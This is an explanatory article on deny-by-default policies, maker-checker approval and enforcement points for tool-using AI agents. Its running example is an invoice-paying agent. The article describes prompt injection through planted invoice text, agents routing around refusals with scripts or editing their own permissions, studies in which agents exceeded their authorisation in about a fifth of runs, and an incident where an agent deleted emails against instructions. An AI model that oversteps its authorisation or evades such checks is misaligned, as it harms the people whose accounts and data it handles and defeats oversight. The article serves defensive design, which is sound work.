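# Deny-by-default authorisation and two-party commit for autonomous AI agents

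## Background: permissions, defaults and the second signature

Deny by default and two-party commit are two rules for controlling what an AI agent may do. An agent here is a language model that acts by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. Under deny by default, the system refuses every action unless a rule explicitly permits it. Under two-party commit, one party prepares an action and a different party must approve it before it takes lasting effect. Computer scientists worked out the first rule in the 1960s and 1970s, when many users had begun to share one machine, and banks and railways used versions of the second well before that. Both matter for agents because companies now let agents pay bills, delete files and change live systems, where a mistake can be hard to undo.

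### From a proposed call to a payment

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads the invoices that arrive by email, compares each with the company's orders, and pays those that match. It has just read an invoice for 4,800 euros and is about to pay it.

The language model inside the agent produces only text, so it cannot move money itself. Part of that text is a tool call, a request that consists of a tool's name (here, "create payment") and its arguments (the supplier, the bank account, the amount, the invoice number). Ordinary software around the model carries out the call by sending the request to the bank with a credential, such as a password or an access token. The credential identifies the principal, which is the person, service or agent in whose name the request is made. The bank checks the credential and books the payment. The money leaving the account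 is the effect, the lasting change the action makes outside the agent. The commit is the moment when the effect becomes durable, and so the last point at which anyone can withhold it. The software then returns the bank's reply to the model as more text, and the model proposes its next call.

A control that must hold whatever the model does has to act between the model's proposal and its execution. A line in the model's instructions, such as "never pay more than 1,000 euros", acts earlier. It makes some proposals less likely but cannot block a proposal once the model has made it. Blocking requires an enforcement point, a component that consults the policy and can then stop the action. The policy is the set of written rules that map a requested action to allow, ask or deny.

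An agent with a payment tool has the capability to pay, but it still needs authorisation to make a particular call, with particular arguments, at a particular time. An agent that pays the same supplier every month always has the capability, but a payment of 4,800 euros may be unauthorised today because the company has already paid that invoice, or because the supplier's account number changed yesterday and nobody has confirmed the change. Removing the tool would block legitimate payments as well as the bad one, so most of the difficulty lies in authorisation.

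### Four principles from 1975

The usual starting point for thinking about authorisation is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They conceded that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and instead offered eight design principles drawn from experience. Four of these principles apply directly to agents.

They call deny by default "fail-safe defaults", credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, and state it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The argument is that any large system will contain omissions, so it is better to have the kind that people notice. Suppose the invoice agent may pay only the suppliers on an approved list, and somebody forgets to add one. The payment fails, the supplier telephones, and somebody corrects the list. If the agent may instead pay anyone except the accounts on a list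 of known fraudsters, and one fraudster is missing from it, the money goes out and nothing looks wrong. The argument covers only omissions. A rule that permits too much, such as "any payment to any account", lets money out unnoticed, just as a gap in a blocklist does.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. A check on the payment tool achieves little if the agent can also open a browser and pay through the bank's website. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. Of the four principles, this one has had the poorest reception. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of security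 practice while complete mediation had failed to thrive. This is a problem for deny by default, which protects only the routes where access is checked.

Least privilege means giving a principal only the permissions its task needs. For example, an invoice agent can pay existing suppliers but cannot add new ones or open the payroll. The agent may make as many mistakes as before, but each can do less damage, and there are fewer programs to audit after an incident.

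Two-party commit in computing derives from the fourth principle, separation of privilege. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident or deception can unlock it. In the invoice case, the agent prepares the payment and a colleague in the finance department releases it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the idea applied to computers. They include programs among the possible key-holders, so the second party need not be human.

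The paper's use of the word "capability" can mislead a modern reader. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object, and much security writing still treats holding a capability as having authorisation. In the sense that matters for the invoice agent, a capability is only a tool the agent is able to use, with or without authorisation.

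### Why two people

The two-person rule predates the Cold War, though many people think it was invented then. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written at Sandia National Laboratories, traces it back at least to 1855, when an English railway company carried gold towards Paris in safes with two different locks. The company placed the keys so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves still emptied the safes, because the locks were sound but the keys were poorly guarded: they copied one with an insider's help and the other after finding it in an unlocked cupboard.

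American banks adopted the rule because of liability, since a company that could open a customer's safe deposit box on its own had trouble proving that it had not done so. Pedersen recounts that in 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised such companies never to keep a key to a rented box, and to open and close the vault with two people present. The committee also complained of attendants who handled both keys while the customer was out of sight. By 1914 one company could tell a court that the customer and the company had to act together to open a box.

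Jerome Wiesner, who chaired President Kennedy's Science Advisory Committee, wrote in a 1962 memorandum that coded locks on nuclear weapons were meant to guard against "an individual psychotic", unauthorised use by American or allied forces, and seizure by an outside group. The two-person rule that the air force later adopted also covers honest error. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) gives the rule's purpose as ensuring that a lone individual cannot perform "an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure" on a weapon. Being present was not enough, as each member of the pair had to know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. The air force kept the requirement for a competent second person when it replaced this instruction with a broader one, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020).

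In missile silos, the physical layout also enforces the two-person rule. Launching takes two keys, and *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, explains that the switches are too far apart for one person to turn both keys in the short time allowed. The two officers check only that the launch order is genuine, not whether the president, who needs no second signature, was right to give it. Similarly, an approver, the person or automated system that gives or withholds the second signature, can confirm that a payment matches its invoice without asking whether the company should have ordered the goods.

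Banks call their version maker-checker, or the four-eyes principle. Kayhan (2024), in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, a note for Citi's business customers, describes a maker who creates a payment request and a checker who reviews and approves it, and gives human fallibility as a reason for having both. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Circular on Implementation of Two Factor Authentication for Internal Banking Processes* (2015) imposed maker-checker on every deposit bank in response to insider abuse, in particular identity theft and the abuse of authorisation. The Reserve Bank of India's *Two Tier checking in RTGS Transactions* requires banks in the national system for immediate settlement to have a maker-checker step at data entry. This was a response to rising volume, as transactions in that system had more than doubled in a year, to 13.37 million.

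In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied this bookkeeping tradition to computer security. They argued that earlier research had served the military's interest in secrecy and neglected integrity, the commercial interest in keeping records correct. Their paper prompted a workshop that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their proposed policy as a combination of separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction changes data only through a program that keeps the books consistent, such as one that never debits an account without crediting another. Separation of duties divides a task so that no single party can complete it alone. The division can apply to each transaction instead of each job. A clerk may then prepare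 some vouchers and issue cheques for others, so long as he never issues a cheque for a voucher he prepared.

A second person can check a change by making it themselves instead of reading and approving it. Pedersen describes an experimental system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh in which two administrators must each make the same change to a computer, and the change takes effect only if the two versions match. When the researchers asked test users to add a backdoor, every user chose a different method, so none of the changes matched and the system detected them all. It would not have detected a backdoor if two administrators had agreed on the method beforehand.

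Requiring a second party protects unevenly against error, fraud and stolen credentials. It catches errors only if the checker notices them and knows enough to recognise them. It makes fraud harder because the fraudster needs an accomplice. It also makes a stolen credential much less useful, since a thief with the maker's password can prepare payments but not release them.

A two-person rule is weakest against coercion, because an attacker has to threaten only two people instead of one. In 1983, an insider told robbers which two guards at the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow each knew part of the vault combination. The robbers threatened both guards and left with three tons of gold. In Belfast in 2004, criminals seized the families of two Northern Bank officials who held vault keys, and the officials let them in.

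Some professions have decided that the rule's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Pedersen reports that laboratories working with dangerous pathogens resisted a mandatory two-person rule. In 2009, a Defense Science Board task force acknowledged that the rule might help against insiders, but described it as onerous, expensive and physically risky for the second person, who must also be in the laboratory.

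### When the actor is an agent

All of these arrangements were developed for human makers. An agent is faster and can propose many payments in a row before anyone has looked at the first, so a rule that permits too much may have cost the company many times 4,800 euros by the time somebody reads the bank statement.

An agent also improvises. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that flaws which open an unwanted path go unnoticed because people in normal use do not try improper paths. An agent that is refused may, without malice, look for another way to finish its task, such as a different tool or a reworded request. Its ordinary work can therefore reach rarely used parts of a system, which makes complete mediation, the principle that Smith found neglected, considerably more important than it was for human users.

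An invoice is written by an outsider, and a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, as text. A sentence in the invoice stating that the supplier has changed banks can therefore alter the model's next tool call. Security researchers call this prompt injection when it is deliberate. The bank would notice nothing, because the request arrives in the right format and with a valid credential. Clerks fall for false invoices too, but employers can vet clerks, and every industry that Pedersen reviewed relies on some form of vetting or credentials for the people it trusts with joint control. An agent has no criminal record or credit history to check. Testing can partly replace vetting, though an agent that behaved well on last month's invoices may still go wrong on one written to mislead it.

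The last difference comes from how companies set up their agents, and they can change it. Agents often run under the permissions of the person who started them. If the invoice agent uses an accounts clerk's login, it can do whatever the clerk can do, which may include editing supplier records and releasing colleagues' payments. This violates least privilege and obscures who did what. Saltzer and Schroeder define the principal as the unit of accountability in a computer system, but the bank's log will attribute the agent's payment to the clerk. If the clerk's login can also approve payments and the bank does not require two different people, the agent can both prepare and release a payment, like the attendants of 1904 who held both keys. Giving the agent its own identity, with permission to prepare payments but not release them, removes that danger. The agent can still prepare the 4,800-euro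 payment, but the bank will hold it until somebody else signs.

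## How a policy decides whether to allow, ask or refuse

Before the 4,800-euro payment reaches the bank, the company's software can check it against a policy. The check starts with a request that describes the proposed action in a fixed form. In Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), a request names a principal, an action, a resource and a context. For the invoice agent, the principal is the agent's own identity, the action is the tool "create payment" and the resource is the supplier's account. The context holds any other details the rules need, such as the amount and the order number. AWS designed Cedar for ordinary multi-user applications, but its *Understanding Cedar policies* also describes using Cedar for agents, where a rule can refer to the arguments of a tool call.

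A program called the evaluator then finds the rules that match the request, resolves any conflict between them, applies a default if none matches, and returns an answer. It contains no language model, so the same request, rules and data always produce the same answer, and an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot change how it applies the rules. The answer can still be wrong if the evaluator relies on the agent for facts. A misled agent may report that a thief's account belongs to a supplier, so the evaluator should look up the account number in the company's records.

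### A policy for the invoice agent

A short policy for the invoice agent could have four rules:

1. Permit the agent to read invoices, orders and supplier records.
2. Permit the agent to pay in euros if the account is the one in the supplier's record and the amount matches an unpaid order.
3. Ask before any payment above 1,000 euros.
4. Forbid any payment to an account whose number has changed, unless a member of staff has confirmed the change.

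The evaluator refuses a call if a forbid rule matches or if no permit rule does. Otherwise, its decision is "ask" if an ask rule also matches, and "allow" if only permit rules match.

| Request | Matching rules | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 4,800 euros to the account in the supplier's record, for an unpaid order | 2 (permit), 3 (ask) | Ask |
| Pay 600 euros for an unpaid order, to an account number that changed yesterday and that nobody has confirmed | 2 (permit), 4 (forbid) | Refuse |
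| Replace the account number in a supplier's record | None | Refuse |

A colleague must now review the 4,800-euro payment. The 600-euro payment matches rule 2 because the new account number is already in the supplier's record, so only rule 4 stops it. If the account had not changed, the payment would have gone through. If the agent tries to replace an account number after reading an invoice that claims the supplier has changed banks, the evaluator refuses, even though the policy's author did not anticipate this case.

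The ask rule applies only to calls that a permit rule already covers. The policy refuses all other calls. If it asked for approval instead, a colleague in a hurry could approve the new account number with one click, even though nobody had considered whether a rule should permit it.

In *Authorization Closure Graph*, a preprint about agents for airlines and shops, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate three situations. If a call breaks a business rule, their system blocks it, even if the user approves it. If a fact is missing, the system looks it up. If the user's authority is missing, the system asks only for that authority. For example, if a user has capped a fare at 100 dollars and the current quote is 120, the system asks whether to raise the cap for that booking and leaves the approval for a second passenger unchanged.

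### When two rules disagree

The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to read the rules from the top and stop at the first match, as many firewalls do. With the invoice policy, the evaluator would stop at rule 2 for both payments, so it would pay the 4,800 euros without asking and send the 600 euros to the unconfirmed account. Moving the forbid rule and the ask rule to the top would fix this, but anyone who edits the policy must then preserve that order. If somebody put the ask rule above the forbid rule, the evaluator would ask about a large payment to an unconfirmed account instead of refusing it.

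The order of the rules doesn't matter in Cedar. Its evaluator finds every rule that matches a request, and allows the request only if at least one of them is a permit rule and none is a forbid rule. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a matching forbid rule always overrides permit rules and that a request without a matching permit rule is always denied. One advantage is that people can understand a forbid rule without reading the rest of the policy, because no permit rule, even one added later, can weaken it. The drawback is that exceptions have to go inside the forbid rule, like the "unless" in rule 4.

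Cedar returns only allow or deny, so a company that wants an "ask" outcome has to add it. Its software could evaluate each request twice, once as it stands and once as if a colleague had approved it. If only the second evaluation allows the request, the software asks a colleague for approval.

Coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's computer, usually keep their rules in a settings file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and a more specific rule gets no priority over a broader one. A company can also run its own script, called a hook, before each call. The hook can refuse the call, but according to Anthropic, the deny and ask rules still apply if the hook returns "allow".

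Docker's rule files for agents look similar to Claude Code's, but their allow rules take precedence over ask rules. Suppose a team allows all commands that begin with "git" but requires approval for "git push", which publishes code to a shared server. Claude Code will ask before running "git push", but Docker's software will run it without asking. A team that copies its rules from Claude Code to Docker could lose the approval step without noticing.

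The default also differs. When no rule matches, Claude Code's response depends on its permission mode setting. In Manual mode, it runs commands it recognises as read-only and asks about the rest. This is weaker than deny by default because a person may approve a command that the rules didn't anticipate.

### Forbidden lists and unchecked arguments

Saltzer and Schroeder argued for listing permitted actions on the grounds that people notice a missing permission but overlook a missing prohibition. A list of prohibitions has a further weakness when agents type commands, because the same command can take many forms. A deny rule in Claude Code compares a pattern with the text of the command, so it does not match the same program called in a different form. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". Permit rules also miss unusual forms, but a command they miss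 does not run without approval. A permit rule loses this advantage if it is too broad, for instance if it permits a program that can launch any other program.

A list of permitted tools is also not enough, because whether a call is harmful often depends on its arguments. The invoice agent uses the same tool to pay a supplier and to pay a thief. Checking one argument does not help much if another is wrong. A rule that limits the amount but ignores the account would still allow repeated small payments to a thief. For this reason, Anthropic lets deny and ask rules in Claude Code, but not allow rules, depend on the value of a single argument.

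It is easy to overlook arguments that the agent leaves out. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a particular value of an argument never matches a call that omits the argument. A similar rule against payments in dollars would miss a payment with no stated currency, which the bank might book in dollars. Rule 2 of the invoice policy permits only payments in euros, so no rule matches a payment without a currency and the policy refuses it.

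The opposite problem arises when a call contains an argument that the policy's author has never seen. Suppose the bank adds an "urgent" option that skips its usual waiting period. Rule 2 does not mention the option, so an urgent payment would still match. An evaluator that fails closed refuses any call with an argument the policy does not cover, until somebody decides how to handle it.

### When the check cannot be completed

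The evaluator may also lack a fact it needs. For example, the supplier's record may not show whether anyone has confirmed the new account, or the database may not respond in time. Failing closed means refusing in both cases. Refusing delays the payment, but the company may be unable to recover money sent to a thief.

If a rule produces an error, Cedar skips it and decides as if the rule did not exist, so it does not always fail closed. Skipping a broken permit rule is safe because it can only lead to a refusal, but skipping a broken forbid rule can let a bad action through. For example, if rule 4 produces an error because the supplier's record has no confirmation field, rule 2 still matches and the 600-euro payment goes through.

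Cedar's documentation defends this choice on the grounds that an application that works well with 100 rules might otherwise suddenly refuse everything because the 101st contains an error. Cedar 4.11.0 has no other mode, although a comment in its source code records that the developers debated some. Cedar does report which rules failed, so software that calls it for an agent that spends money can and should refuse the payment whenever a forbid rule is among them.

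It is better to catch the error before the policy goes live. Cutler and colleagues describe a validator that checks rules against a description of the application's data and rejects any rule that reads an optional field without first testing whether the field exists. With that test added, rule 4 gives a definite result when the confirmation is missing, and the payment remains forbidden.

Claude Code asks the user for approval when it cannot fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. This works while a developer is there to answer. If the agent runs overnight, the policy has to treat an unanswered request as a refusal.

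### Policies written for a single task

A permanent policy has to cover every task an agent might receive, so it permits more than any one task needs. An office agent needs permission to send email for some tasks, but not to summarise the inbox. Writing a separate policy by hand for each task would take longer than doing the task itself.

In the preprint *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the policy. It reads the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes rules for which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. An ordinary program then checks each call against the forbid rules first and the permit rules second, and blocks any call that matches neither. The model writes this first policy before any outside text arrives, so an attacker who controls only emails or web pages cannot influence it.

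If a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, the model cannot identify the tools it requires until the agent has opened the email. Progent therefore lets the model propose a new policy after a tool returns its result. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the new policy with the old one. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it permits only calls that the old one also permitted. Any other change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. For example, restricting Slack messages to one recipient takes effect automatically, but adding the email tool needs approval.

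Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt-injection benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, Slack and office work, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that agents maintained their success at legitimate tasks on both benchmarks. A simpler defence removed whole tools that a task did not seem to need. It stopped fewer attacks in AgentDojo and blocked more legitimate work, because it could not allow a tool for one recipient and refuse it for another.

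These figures probably overstate what Progent would add to a current agent. They come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is easier to mislead than some later ones. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another. Progent cannot stop such attacks because the task requires booking a hotel.

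The headline results also do not test the solver's guarantee. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user, so the low attack success rates reflect the quality of the policies the model wrote. The first policy, without any updates, cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but this assumes an alert reviewer who would reject a malicious recipient. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so the reviewer would have little to do.

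*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, that people make mistakes writing them, and that planted text might loosen a policy during an update. The solver detects every loosening, but somebody still has to reject the bad ones, and it cannot check whether the first policy was good.

### Permissions that only shrink

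Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare, does not let an agent gain permissions during a task. Somebody writes a template of permissions for each type of task, such as reconciling accounts. When a task starts, the software grants only those permissions in the template that the person or service behind the task also holds. The system refuses every action outside them, and an agent that needs more has to wait for a newly authorised task.

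Below the ceiling, an agent's permissions can only shrink. The policy states in advance which data are protected and which permissions the agent loses by reading them. In Silverlock's example, an agent collects a report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. At first it may also open a support case with the processor. Once it has collected the report, it loses access to the processor and to support cases. It can still use the two ledgers and post a summary in a fixed format, but nothing else. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, and the software refuses the call, which it would have allowed at the start of the task.

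The four rules for the invoice agent would miss this kind of attack because they are applied to the details of each call separately. A leak can consist of two calls that are each acceptable alone, one that reads the data and one that sends something out. Cloudflare's model covers the combination. The software withholds the protected report until every enforcement point has confirmed that it applies the new limits, so that the agent is restricted before it receives the report. If any enforcement point times out or returns an error, the agent doesn't get the report.

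Silverlock presents no measurements and concedes that broad restrictions will also block harmless actions. For example, an invoice agent that lost its email tool when it opened the ledger could not then email a supplier about a discrepancy. Progent would let somebody restore the tool during the task, which is more convenient but gives a planted instruction another chance to take effect.

### Who maintains the rules

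With templates, the number of policies grows with the number of task types instead of the number of runs, so people can realistically write and review them. Silverlock adds a procedure for correcting them using the logs. The software proposes removing a permission that many successful runs never used, or adding one when legitimate work keeps failing without it. A person then decides whether to accept the change, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden call until it looks routine, and an unused permission may be essential for a rare recovery. Changes apply only to future tasks.

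In coding agents, users build part of the policy by answering approval prompts. A developer who answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a command in Claude Code saves a rule that applies to future sessions in the same project. This is a standing grant, a permission given once that covers later actions of a stated kind. The developer may have been thinking only of the current command when giving it.

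A small edit to a policy can change more than its author intended. Cutler and colleagues describe a tool that compares two sets of Cedar rules and, if they differ, produces a request that one set allows and the other refuses. In their example, a rewritten rule was supposed to stop interns from creating task lists, but the tool showed that it also stopped them from viewing the lists they owned.

### After a refusal

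An agent that learns nothing from a refusal may repeat the call. By default, Progent returns a message that gives the reason and adds, "Please try other tools or arguments and continue to finish the user task". This helps when an attack has diverted the agent into an action such as sending an email, because the agent can drop the blocked email and return to the user's task. The message also encourages the agent to look for another way to do what was blocked. That is tolerable under deny by default, since any other way also needs a permit rule. If the policy were a list of forbidden actions, the same message would encourage the agent to look for harmful actions missing from the list.

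Progent can instead end the run or ask the user to decide. In Claude Code, a developer who answers "No" can add a comment, which the agent receives as the reason before it continues. If the developer adds no comment in the main conversation, the agent stops. A rule that denies an entire tool hides it from the model, so in most cases the model never proposes calling it.

In the preprint *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow the approval or rejection they receive. They gave GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 the same 100 customer-service cases from an online shop, and ran each case twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The agents never carried out the rejected action in the 300 runs with a rejection. In 293 of the 300 runs with an approval, they completed everything the customer had approved,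 which was sometimes several actions.

Nothing in the experiment would have blocked a rejected action, so the zero failures reflect the models' own restraint. Zero failures in 100 runs per model is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7% for each. In five of the seven unfinished runs, the agent asked for confirmation again instead of finishing approved work, once because it had a price difference to disclose. In another, it confused the address in the customer's profile with the address on the order. In the last, it lost track of an exchange postponed earlier in the conversation. In a follow-up, GPT-6.1-Sol's completions rose from 142 to 150 out of 150 when the approval restated the exact action, but the gain came from only three tasks and could be chance.

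The software around the models lost much more approved work. In one set of tests, CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded every approval correctly but failed to resume 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when approvals for two parallel actions arrived in one reply, only one of the actions went ahead.

Deng and colleagues replayed 59 publicly available workflows built with n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and found four that carried out the action after a person had rejected it. Three of them never checked the person's answer. The fourth had a separate branch for rejections, but that branch set the status to "Approved".

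## Where the refusal is enforced

A policy decision has no effect unless something enforces it. Some n8n workflows, for example, went ahead with an action after a person had rejected it. A company can put the enforcement point in several places, from a few lines of code beside the agent to the bank's own systems, but an instruction to the model cannot serve as one.

### Why an instruction is only a request

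If a user tells an agent to suggest which emails to delete and then wait for approval, the requirement to wait is only a sentence in the model's input. It holds as long as the sentence stays there and the model follows it as the user meant.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested how often agents stay within such limits when nothing else enforces them. The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. They turned each case into a task in a simulated environment and specified in advance what would count as finishing it and which actions would exceed the request. In one task, a user wants help with a compilation error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code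 in a forum reply.

The 286 tasks differed in setting, stakes and pressure on the agent. Four models attempted each task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agent could always ask a simulated user questions, and this user refused improper proposals. By design, the environment did not block unauthorised actions, so only the model's own restraint could prevent them.

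Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and framework. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when the environment contained a malicious instruction and in 23.5% under ordinary pressure. A perfect filter for prompt injection would therefore still leave many unauthorised actions. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often (14.0% against 21.6%), though this is only a correlation.

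Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. That is too strong, because the tasks come from known failures and each contains some pressure to overstep, so the rate for routine work is probably lower. However, they counted only actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed other violations. The results look worse than those of Deng and colleagues, whose agents obeyed a rejection in all 300 runs, but those agents had been explicitly told "no", while many of the agents in this study had to judge for themselves what a request allowed.

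An agent can also lose an instruction altogether. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to an agent called OpenClaw. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, shortening earlier text to make room for more, and Yue says this removed the instruction. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to shut down its processes. Windows Central says hundreds of emails were lost, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempted deletion that continued despite repeated commands to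 stop.

The agent then apologised and reported that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. The new rule is also text for the model to follow, so it has the same weakness as the first. A credential that only let the agent read and label emails would have blocked deletion, whatever instructions the model retained.

### Five places to stop an action

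Suppose the invoice agent's payment is refused, and the agent then writes a short script that sends the same request to the bank. Whether anything stops the script depends on where the check runs.

| Enforcement point | What it can see | What it can stop | What lies outside its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callback inside the agent's process | The tool's name and arguments | Calls that take the framework's normal route | Code that calls the tool directly |
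| Software that runs the agent | Every call the model proposes, and the task | Any proposed call, before it starts | What a script does once it is running |
| Operating-system sandbox | Files, processes and network connections | Any of these, whichever program attempts it | The meaning of a permitted connection, such as who receives a payment |
| Separate gateway | The calls it relays, with their arguments | Any call it relays | Local files and commands, and connections that go round it |
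| The resource itself | Every request that reaches it, and its own records | Any change to its own data | The task behind the request, and actions elsewhere |

A callback is a function that a developer registers with the agent's framework, which runs it before each tool call. It is easy to add and receives all the call's arguments, but it shares a process with other code that may interfere with it. *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language with mathematical proofs for its core functions, but acknowledges that the boundary around the check "does not isolate arbitrary Python code". The proofs show that the check decides correctly, but they don't prevent other code in the process from altering or skipping it.

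*Stop Means Stop* (2026) puts the check at the one point where a framework starts its tools, and adds a program that searches the source code for calls that bypass the check. The search misses calls whose target is determined only at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries, so it can catch a developer's oversight but can't guarantee that no call bypasses the check.

Claude Code applies its deny, ask and allow rules in the software that runs the agent. This level suits rules about the task because the software has access to the user's request. However, *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at this level can check only the actions an agent declares. When the invoice agent runs its script, the software detects the command to start a program but not the payment made inside that program. *Agent-Warden* (2026) notes a similar gap in activity logs, which may not record what generated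 scripts and the programs they start do.

An operating-system sandbox does cover the script, since any program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file or a network connection. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a sandbox that can block one harmful system call inside a tool and let the rest of the tool's work continue. A preset profile covers the expected calls, and a language model decides whether any others are necessary and safe. People don't have to write a rule for every file, but calls outside the profile are no longer denied by default, and the decision again depends on a model that planted text might mislead. AgentBouncer then reuses the model's decisions for the rest of the run, and can extend a permission from one file to the whole folder. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against reusing earlier checks in this way.

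A sandbox usually cannot read encrypted traffic, so it may detect a connection to the bank but be unable to identify the payee. A gateway can identify the payee because it relays the call itself. *guardscope* (2026) gives two examples from Microsoft. Agent Governance Toolkit applies fixed rules to every tool call that passes through it, and Agent 365 routes calls to registered tool servers through a gateway that enforces policy on each call. An agent that reaches an unregistered server by another route bypasses the gateway.

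A company can close that route by combining the two. *Stop Means Stop* describes a rule in the operating system's kernel that blocks a tool's network connections to every address except the gateway's. In the paper's demonstration, the tool could connect to the gateway but not to other addresses. The script would then have to send its payment through the gateway, where the policy applies. The gateway can also keep the bank credential so the agent never holds it, but an attacker who took over the gateway would have the credential.

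Kairos also makes the operating system's boundary the agent's only way out, and its monitor can allow, refuse or hold an action. The monitor can stage a change to stored data and discard it later, but it has to delay a message to an outside party because the message can't be undone once sent. If the monitor finally refuses an action, it must tell the agent, which would otherwise continue as if the action had taken effect.

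The resource is the last place to stop an action, and the only one that every route must pass through. If the resource is a bank account, the bank also has the current balance and the account's history. But it does not know that the agent was supposed only to check an invoice, not pay it, and its customers can use only the controls it offers. Rules about the task therefore belong near the agent, while any limit that must hold on every route belongs at the resource or at a gateway the agent cannot bypass.

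### What the credential allows

The bank identifies the agent only by its credential, so the credential's permissions limit what the agent can do there, whatever route it takes. A company can issue the agent a short-lived token for one task, with only the permissions that task needs, instead of letting it inherit the permissions of the person who started it.

Expiry limits how long a stolen or forgotten token remains useful, while scope limits the damage it can do before it expires. A token that expires after an hour but covers an entire account still gives an agent plenty of time to delete everything in it.

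PegasusAI Studio is a web platform on which scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations. At the start of each session, it creates a new token for the job scheduler (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026, *Pegasus AI Studio*), but the token's permissions are broad. The agent runs under the scientist's own identity and can do nothing the scientist could not. This suits shared research computers, whose operators want a known person to answer for every job. But as when the invoice agent uses a clerk's login, the permissions may be too broad, and the records do not distinguish the agent from the person.

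Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point takes the opposite view. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent*, he argues that an agent needs its own account, minimal permissions and audit trail. He is right about the invoice agent, because the bank can require a second person only if it can tell the agent from the clerk.

An attacker can misuse even a narrow credential by misleading the program that holds it into acting on the attacker's behalf. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. For example, someone who writes a false invoice cannot pay money from the company's account, but the invoice agent can. If a sentence planted in the invoice leads the agent to change the payee, the attacker has used the agent's authority. Removing the agent's other permissions would not help, because the agent needs permission to pay suppliers to do its job.

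The defence is again to look up the payee in the company's own records. Agenra supports such trusted lookups, but its developers concede that if an attacker has altered the directory, the monitor will follow its rule correctly and still use the wrong address. If the bank offered tokens valid only for one order and one payee, it would do the checking instead.

### Settings the agent must not change

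An agent that can edit its own policy can remove the restrictions in it. This is a practical concern for coding agents, which are built to edit files and often keep their permission settings in ordinary files.

In PegasusAI Studio, an agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking. By default, it must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Thareja and colleagues explain that such a write could alter the agent's permissions by changing its own configuration or a file that runs whenever the user opens a command line. Submitting a computation also requires approval, even if the user has turned off approval prompts for routine commands.

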